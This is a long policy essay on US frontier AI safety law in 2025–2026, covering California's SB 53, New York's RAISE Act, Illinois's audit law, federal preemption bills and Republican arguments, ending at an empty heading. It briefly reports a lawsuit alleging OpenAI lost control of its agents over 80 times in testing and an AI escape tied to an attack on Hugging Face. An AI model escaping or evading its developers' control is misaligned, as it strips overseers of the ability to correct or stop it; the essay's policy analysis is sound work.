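There is little evidence on whether companies follow the law, partly because SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests and because the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

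The published documents are easier to check. Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* lists a separate compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for the law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its newest models without risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. The accusation does not prove a violation, but outsiders could make it only because the law had turned the company's promises into legal duties.

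California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

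Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to any business. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. But it also lets a court order a company to change its practices and give up profits, while SB 53 provides only for fines. The state can also use the unfair competition law to act on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 may yet matter in the case.

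The attack also changed OpenAI's position. The company had opposed SB 1047 and, along with Meta, lobbied against SB 53, according to McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic had shifted earlier, from qualified support for SB 1047 to a full endorsement of SB 53. But Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret signing the 2024 letter, and Khanna repeated that regulation should be federal.

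### What New York lost

SB 53 first acted as a ceiling in New York. In June 2025 the state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats. It would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

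Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She proposed replacing its text with California's law, almost word for word, according to City & State (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

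The amendments removed New York's ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also replaced thresholds based on the cost of computing with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained an office in the state's financial regulator with the power to write rules, which could let New York tighten some requirements without passing another law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

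Hochul had a reasonable case for matching California, since companies would have to follow one set of rules instead of two. But California had already settled for a weaker law. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the same argument would have favoured a stronger New York law.

### What Illinois added

Illinois started from the same text and added to it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. MeriTalk reports that it passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. Democrats held 78 seats in the House, so at least 32 Republicans voted for it. California's SB 53, by contrast, had only Democratic sponsors.

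Both Illinois chambers voted before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain the result. Trade groups objected to the bill, though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it (Particle News). By then the largest developers already had to write frameworks for California and would soon have to for New York, so an audit was a smaller step than it would have been in 2024. Illinois also barred its cities and counties from regulating AI, but safety advocates gave up little in that concession.

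Auditors will check only whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The audits start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), two years after SB 1047's audits would have begun. A former OpenAI employee similarly told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years.

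### A floor for disclosure

Other states have copied California's requirement that companies publish safety frameworks, and have added faster incident reports, larger fines for repeat violations and audits. So far, no state has restored the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unsafe releases or the shutdown requirement that California dropped. Those clauses would have made a company change a dangerous model rather than only describe it.

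California may now go further than SB 53. On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which the Assembly's speaker co-wrote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks it brings SB 53 closer to "what it should have been in the first place". SB 27 would limit how much computing developers can use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models to build better ones. SB 11 would impose a moratorium. All three bills are new and may fail, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a federal draft could also override parts of them.

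Supporters of gradual lawmaking can fairly say that SB 53 gave legislators something to amend. But the pressure to amend it came mainly from an attack that its reporting rule had missed. Hugging Face was the first outside company known to have been harmed, and it alerted OpenAI.

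## What did the offer to override state AI laws buy in Congress?

Once the largest AI developers faced safety laws in California, New York and Illinois and could expect more, they had a reason to want a federal law that would override them. AI safety advocates could ask for federal safety rules in return. Members of both parties tried to make that trade in 2026 and produced a detailed bill with three sponsors from each party. But by early December Congress had not passed that bill or any other frontier safety law, and the newest bills would not override stronger state laws.

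### The case for a trade

In 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws that offered safety advocates almost nothing in return. A few months later, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, the policy writer Anton Leicht urged them to seek a better deal, in which Congress would override a fairly broad set of state AI laws and pass narrow but strong rules for frontier models.

Leicht's argument is mostly about timing. As AI enters daily life, he expects voters to care much more about jobs and children than about catastrophes. The groups that joined safety advocates to defeat the moratorium all had state laws to defend, but a labour union has little reason to fight for rules on frontier models. If a large AI bill needed one more vote, its frontier clauses would be the easiest to cut. A new industry-backed campaign fund, Leading the Future, had $100 million to spend, and he thought it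 would target those clauses.

He also warned against waiting for the November 2026 elections. Even a sympathetic Democratic majority could not get a partisan bill through the Senate, and the new Congress would not meet until January 2027, by which time several more generations of AI models would have come out.

Leicht was responding to Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had published his own draft statute. Ball's draft would set national rules for developers but let states regulate how people use AI and keep their general laws, such as consumer protection and contract law. A state could punish a company that used a model to defraud its customers, but it could not tell the developer how to train the model. Ball offered safety advocates little more than a federal copy of California's SB 53. Leicht thought that was too little, because they already had SB 53. He wanted at least light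 testing before release or rules aimed at the largest companies.

Leicht acknowledges that the override has to be broader than the safety rules, or the industry has no reason to accept his terms. Safety advocates would therefore be giving up some laws that other people had won. He suggests that Congress could deal with child safety and similar concerns in separate bills, but the groups losing their state laws would have no guarantee of that.

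### The case against

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum set by Congress, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The recent record supports him in one respect, since three states enacted frontier safety laws between September 2025 and July 2026 and Congress enacted none.

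Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, was less opposed to the idea of a national law. He told Roll Call that a federal standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". This test is useful because it compares the state protections an override removes with the federal rules that come with it, and a bill could in principle meet it.

Preemption also divides Republicans. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas congressman, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House and much of the industry wanted an override, but some activists on the right wanted their states to regulate AI. A sponsor who offers preemption to win some Republican votes can therefore lose others.

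### The June draft

The first serious attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan said she was persuaded by the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April.

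The sponsors described the draft in pro-innovation terms. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Trahan promised to meet the threats from AI "without smothering American innovation". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that fifty different state laws would leave the country behind China. But the draft also contained real duties, which Roll Call sets out:

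- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, including risks from models they used only internally.
- An independent verification organisation, licensed by CAISI, would check each of these developers twice a year. It would judge whether the framework was adequate as well as whether the company followed it.
- Developers would report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent.
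- A company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million a day.
- CAISI would get a basis in statute and up to $100 million a year for three years.

The proposed fines and funding were much larger than any that existed. A company that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30 million, while SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. CAISI's predecessor received at most $10 million in 2024.

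Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI favours strong rules for frontier models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but thinks that passing it unchanged would have done more harm than good.

His praise rests on the federal power to write detailed regulations. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that covers every required subject in general terms, and California cannot demand a better one. The US Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. Federal rules could have protected the audits too, since the draft told CAISI to write rules on conflicts of interest and allowed it to revoke a bad auditor's licence.

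The draft also had two gaps. It protected whistleblowers who reported a breach of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. It also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could fine a company for refusing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings. Trahan's office told Bullock's side of the debate that it was open to fixing both problems.

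### What "specifically regulating" would cover

In exchange, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model for three years, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The override would therefore have covered laws already in force. States would have kept their general laws and their power to regulate what happened after a developer released a model.

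Trahan's office read this narrowly. In its explanatory document, the office listed two California laws on training data and watermarks, and said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Bullock thinks a court would read it more broadly. Federal courts have often looked at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the AI override by drafting a rule about training as a rule about sales.

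On that reading, the draft would also have overridden parts of a Texas law against building AI systems intended to produce child abuse material, as well as Colorado's law on automated decisions and some California privacy rules. It might also have overridden state laws meant to protect children from chatbots. Those laws apply to the companies that operate chatbots, but complying may require someone to train the model differently. Ball's distinction between making a model and using it, though clear in a statute, is therefore much harder to apply to engineering work.

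Bullock worries most that the draft would have blocked future state laws. State legislators would probably have passed stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. Because Congress finds it so hard to pass AI laws, he fears it would then leave a 2026 framework in place indefinitely.

The three-year limit weakens this objection but does not remove it. CAISI's authority would have ended after three years too, so Congress would have had to choose between letting everything lapse and extending it all. Since 2002, Congress has mostly extended the welfare block grant unchanged.

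Bullock suggested fixing the bill with a one-to-one trade, in which federal rules on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports would replace state rules on those three subjects and no others. He thought most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral.

He also warned his allies against simply saying no. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Bullock argues that without a statute, officials will keep improvising in this way.

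Few others were as patient with the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) records. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. The override had not secured the industry's consent to the audits either, as even NetChoice, an industry group that broadly supported the effort, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime".

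### A narrower override in July

On 23 July the same six sponsors introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that this took them seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

The override had shrunk a great deal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers only developer disclosures, outside audits and verification, and incident reports, all limited to catastrophic risk. It expressly protects state laws on minors, businesses' use of AI, and the state's own purchases. The Texas, Colorado and privacy rules that worried Bullock would mostly have survived.

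All three Republican sponsors stayed. Broad preemption had evidently not been a condition of their support, or at least they were willing to accept much less than the June draft had offered. Child safety advocates, who had the most powerful allies, got an exemption, much as Medicaid did in 1996. The override then applied mainly to laws that AI safety advocates had won themselves. That made the bargain fairer, since the people asking for federal safety rules would have given up their own state laws to get them.

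States might even have kept more freedom than the sponsors intended. On the bill's wording, a state could arguably still have passed the clauses that California dropped from SB 1047, because a duty to take reasonable care and a requirement to be able to shut a model down are not disclosures, audits or incident reports. It could not have required a licence, because certification or approval by an outside body counts as verification under the bill.

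The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it also left unclear whether "new" meant created after the federal law or going beyond it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the three existing state laws, while *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* interprets it as stopping states from passing new ones. Companies and attorneys general would have had to litigate which meaning applied.

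Safety advocates also lost the three-year limit, so the override would have lasted until Congress repealed it. The June draft gave CAISI a budget, but the July bill assigned the work to a new under secretary of commerce, a post it created in its list of definitions, and had no section on funding. The Financial Services Authority, which had four and a half supervisors for RBS, shows how little an ambitious mandate can achieve without staff.

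### What the July bill would have added

The bill would cover some companies that the state laws do not, because it counted spending as well as revenue. A developer would be "large" if, over three years, it had earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory with few customers and a very large budget would avoid California's main duties but fall under the federal ones. A second tier, for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need a licensed verifier with access to internal records at any time.

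The federal bill also defined a serious incident more broadly than SB 53, whose definition let the attack on Hugging Face go unreported. The federal definition included "loss of control" without requiring that anyone be hurt. Houchin mentioned that week's escape when she introduced the bill, and the definition would probably have covered it.

The largest addition was a power to stop a model, which no state has. It would have worked as follows:

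1. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could also act without a referral.
2. The secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model, including its use inside the company. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close.
3. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show that the evidence supported the order.
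4. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on fresh findings.
5. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean ten years in prison.

The threshold is high because the bill defines a catastrophe by the same casualty and dollar figures as SB 53 and requires the danger to be present or impending.

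The same section contains a concession that has received less attention than preemption. The section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that reason, as it arguably did with Fable 5, though it could still try to cite another.

Safety advocates have something to offer developers besides overriding state laws. Developers learned in June that the government could force a leading product off the market with no hearing and no deadline. A statute requiring notice, evidence and time limits would protect them from that without taking anything from the states. Companies could truthfully call such a law pro-innovation, and the case for it is stronger than most of what sponsors say about a patchwork of state laws. But a president would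 have to agree to give up that power.

### The talks stall

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The House was slow with AI bills of every kind. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

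The Senate talks involved the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Five days later, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

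The Senate negotiators' draft paired preemption with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, making it the fullest version of the trade so far. It offered safety advocates more than they were offered in June, although Leicht had expected their position to weaken. The talks still stalled before the end of September.

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Many safety advocates also criticised it. Anthropic, the industry's most safety-minded company, was evidently not going to seek preemption by proposing stricter rules than Congress had.

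### Three bills that spare stronger state laws

By 4 December there were three serious frontier bills, and none would override a stronger state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

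| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override of state laws | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, with no end date | Spares stronger state laws | Spares stronger state laws | Spares stronger state laws |
| Main check on developers | Licensed verifiers, twice a year | Annual audits, and continuous checks on the very largest | Licensed verifiers, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government evaluators inside companies, and binding standards |
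| Who is responsible for testing | Private bodies | Private bodies | Private bodies | Private bodies | The government |
| Republican sponsors | Three | Three | None | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of them. It would let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable when their models caused unintended harm to third parties. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once.

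The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer bill is also the only one with a Republican backer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy welcoming the clear rules and outside checks and saying that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states". Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", the opposite of what Carson had feared from the June draft. Maloy is only one supporter, but for her, as for Roy, a bill that overrode state laws would have been harder to support.

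Trahan's experience suggests the opposite. In July she described her bill as "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version no longer fits that description, and Obernolte is not a sponsor, though she says they are still talking. He had wanted preemption for years, so its removal from the bill is probably why he isn't a sponsor.

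The offer to override state AI laws therefore won the support of three House Republicans, who put their names to audits, large fines and a power to halt models. That support had some value, but stricter rules have since appeared in bills that offer no override, one of which has a Republican backer. The offer did not lead to a committee vote, the backing of either party's leaders or a law. It also did little damage, since the override never passed and so cancelled no state law, though it drew advertisements against Trahan at home.

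### When would the trade be worth taking?

Leicht and Carson agree about the dangers of AI far more than they agree about preemption. A simple rule shows where they differ. An advocate should take a deal if it is worth more than refusing, and the value of refusing depends on the chance of a better law later:

Take the deal if D > p × L + (1 − p) × S

Here D is the value of the deal, L is the value of a stronger federal law passed later, S is the value of state laws alone, and p is the chance that the later law passes. Rearranging gives the highest chance at which the deal is still worth taking:

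Break-even p = (D − S) ÷ (L − S)

Suppose we score each outcome from 0 to 100 by how much it reduces catastrophic risk over the next four years, using invented numbers to show how the rule works. State laws alone score 30, a strong later law scores 80 and the deal scores 45. The break-even chance of a strong later law is (45 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30) = 30%. Someone who puts that chance at 20% expects 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 from refusing, and should take the deal. Someone who puts it at 40% expects 50, and should refuse.

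Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each argument matters.

| Assumption | Deal (D) | Later law (L) | States alone (S) | Take the deal if the chance of a later law is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 45 | 80 | 30 | 30% |
| States keep passing stronger laws | 45 | 80 | 40 | 12.5% |
| The later law starts halfway through the period | 45 | 55 | 30 | 60% |
| The override is narrower, as in July | 55 | 80 | 30 | 50% |
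| The override does more harm than the federal rules do good | 25 | 80 | 30 | Never |

The second row is Carson's argument, the third is Leicht's, and the last is Bullock's view of the June draft. In Leicht's row, if a better law takes two years to arrive, the country has only state laws in the meantime, so L falls to the average of 30 and 80. That delay alone doubles the break-even chance. Most of the disagreement over preemption is about how quickly Congress and the states will act, which neither side can know.

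Advocates who accept a deal are endorsing a bill that might still fail, which the rule ignores, and Leicht admits that they could lose their allies by doing so. Let q be the chance that the bill passes with their support, and c the loss from a failed endorsement. If refusing is worth 40 and the deal 45, endorsing is worthwhile only if q × 5 is greater than (1 − q) × c. With an even chance of passage, advocates could accept a loss of up to 5 points. With a one-in-ten chance, the limit is 0.1 × 5 ÷ 0.9, or about half a point. Bullock notes that neither sponsor of the June draft seemed to have their party's leadership behind them, so its chance of passing was probably closer to one in ten than to even. Leicht's answer is for advocates to negotiate in private and commit only when the bill has enough votes to pass.

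Events since June have mostly favoured those who refused. Illinois signed its audit law a month after the June draft appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Both make having no federal law more attractive, though an administration can withdraw an instruction much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face also did a good deal to make frontier safety a popular cause, which Leicht had seen no obvious way for it to become. Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer all cite incidents or threats of this kind.

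His warning about the Senate has held up better. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but a stronger bill would probably still need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a veto override.

If Trahan and Obernolte agree again on something like the July override, advocates will have better alternatives than they did the first time. If state laws alone are scored at 35 instead of 30, to allow for the new audits, and the July deal stays at 55, the break-even chance is (55 − 35) ÷ (80 − 35), or about 44%. An advocate who thinks something like the SAFE AI Act has a better chance than that of becoming law in time should turn down the July terms. The act has one Republican sponsor in the House and none in the Senate, so it is hard to argue that its chance is that high unless another serious incident changes the votes.

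## Which arguments have won Republican support for AI rules?

The offer to override state AI laws attracted three Republican sponsors in 2026, but a year earlier 52 Republican senators had voted against a similar override. The Republicans who led that revolt talked about states' rights, child safety and their distrust of large technology companies, and seldom mentioned innovation. In 2026 worries about national security moved the White House further than any of these arguments had, but they have not yet produced a law.

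### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget, the One Big Beautiful Bill, by 215 to 214. The bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and some members who voted for it had not noticed that provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose opposition would have defeated the bill, said later that she would have voted no if she had known, as Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

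The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but its rules keep out provisions that have little to do with money. Ted Cruz got around this by turning the ban into a "temporary pause" that states would have to accept to get certain broadband grants, according to Inside Privacy. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* reports that he first tied it to a $42 billion programme and then, after the Senate parliamentarian asked for a rewrite, to a new $500 million fund.

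Supporters of the moratorium argued that it would help innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it would end the chaos of fifty different state laws and keep the country ahead of its adversaries. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors.

Cruz made a last attempt to save the pause through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. They agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, such as those protecting children online and people's names and likenesses. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others then complained to her office, and on 30 June she withdrew from the deal. She said the provision could let "Big Tech" keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". The next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

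The revolt was smaller than that margin suggests. The 47 senators on the Democratic side needed only four Republicans, and they had five in Blackburn, Susan Collins, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Once the result was certain, the other Republicans had little reason to cast a recorded vote for the losing side, and Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

### Why the rebels rebelled

Greene called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. The 17 governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, endorsed Trump's goal of American dominance in AI and objected only to losing the power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI and could do nothing if Congress cancelled it, because the legislature would not meet again in regular session for two years. She wanted Texas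 to remain a "light touch" state that did not inhibit innovation, but with guardrails for children.

Some conservatives object to advanced AI on religious grounds. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave people a special place that nothing should take over. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build a greater mind than ours "blasphemous". These objections are about superhuman AI itself, so they are closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates than most arguments about children or jobs are.

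The rebels agreed that Congress should leave the states alone, but not on what any government should require. Unions, libertarians and populists could all support deleting a clause, but a safety law would have to specify who must do what, and on that question a libertarian such as Paul has little in common with Hawley. Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle, but said that states must keep their powers until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy.

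Senators' later actions confirm that the vote showed little about their views on safety rules. Cruz was one of the 99 who voted against the moratorium, but two months later he introduced his SANDBOX Act to waive federal rules. Tillis, who cast the only vote for the moratorium, later rejected Trump's description of AI fears as a "hoax". He suggested that the industry should write safety rules and that Congress could make some of them law, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

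The near-unanimity of the July vote did not last. In November 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described Republicans as openly split over a new attempt to ban state AI laws. Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws, and the White House later opposed a Republican bill in Utah that would have required AI companies to be more open about safety. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, complained that "an unelected federal bureaucrat" was discouraging states from acting. States' rights gave him a good reply to Washington, but the same principle also protects a state that wants no AI rules.

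### Children and Big Tech

Child protection has the best record of producing laws. In the first five months of 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, against publishing real or fake intimate images without consent, with support from both parties and Melania Trump. That September, Matthew Raine told senators that a chatbot had encouraged his 16-year-old son to kill himself and had offered to write the suicide note. Testimony like this can move legislators of any party, but the laws that follow usually cover chatbots and images. A rule that stops a chatbot from discussing suicide with a teenager doesn't require anyone to test whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen.

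Distrust of large technology companies also crosses party lines. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, trace alliances between populists in both parties, such as Hawley with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on antitrust and Blackburn with Richard Blumenthal on children's safety. But they also describe people who oppose AI rules out of the same distrust, because they think only the largest developers could afford to comply. Perault runs AI policy for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which makes this argument itself, so he is not a neutral observer. The argument is still a problem for sponsors, since populists have grounds to suspect a licensing law that OpenAI or Anthropic supports, and exempting small developers answers only part of the complaint.

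### The security turn of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but gave it only to selected companies because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. On 17 April, officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company the Pentagon had blacklisted as a supply-chain risk only weeks earlier. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was already drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the blacklisting.

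In May, the administration briefly seemed ready to go much further. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that new models might have to be proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The White House withdrew the idea within 48 hours of suggesting it (Bailey's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (2026)). Officials then argued over the order itself, and Bessent privately complained about the slow progress (E&E News' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*).

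Trump signed the order on 2 June without a public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Its title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts innovation first. The order created a clearinghouse where companies and the government could share and fix software flaws, and a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their most powerful models before release. Just Security points out that the order expressly created no licensing scheme, and that the president could not have created one without a law to support it. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Treasury runs the clearinghouse, while the departments with most of the expertise only advise.

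Ten days later the Commerce Department's export controls on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI added that this should not become normal practice. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

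People who disagree about regulation agree that the order is involuntary licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it that. So does the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written after the administration finished its "voluntary framework" in August and reportedly declined to publish it. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, worries that an official who can block a laboratory's revenue can demand almost anything in return. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel over military use, which no one can test without published criteria.

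In September, after the attack on Hugging Face and new warnings from the industry, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that he already had "tremendous" power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could police themselves. On 29 September Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, in place of new federal rules (Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026)).

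Trump seems to object to Congress controlling AI models, rather than to all government control, because a statute would limit his own discretion as well as the companies' freedom. If so, his record is not contradictory. The FRONTIER Act introduced in July, for example, would have made the president follow a set procedure before stopping a dangerous model. So although national security is a strong argument for getting this White House to act, it is a weak one for getting it to accept a law.

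Some Republicans in Congress want laws based on the security argument. Hawley's bill with Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. He presents it as bringing some order to what the administration already does informally. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has a bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Neither bill has passed.

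| Argument | What it has won from Republicans | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Three sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, with an override of state laws included | Opponents of safety rules use it more often |
| States' rights | Defeat of the 2025 moratorium | Supplies no federal rule, and protects states that want none |
| Child protection | The Take It Down Act, and exemptions from later overrides | Seldom reaches frontier models |
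| Distrust of Big Tech | Votes against the moratorium | Also an argument against laws that large developers support |
| National security | The June order, and direct government control over some releases | Won no statute, and China is a reason to hurry |

### What Republican voters say

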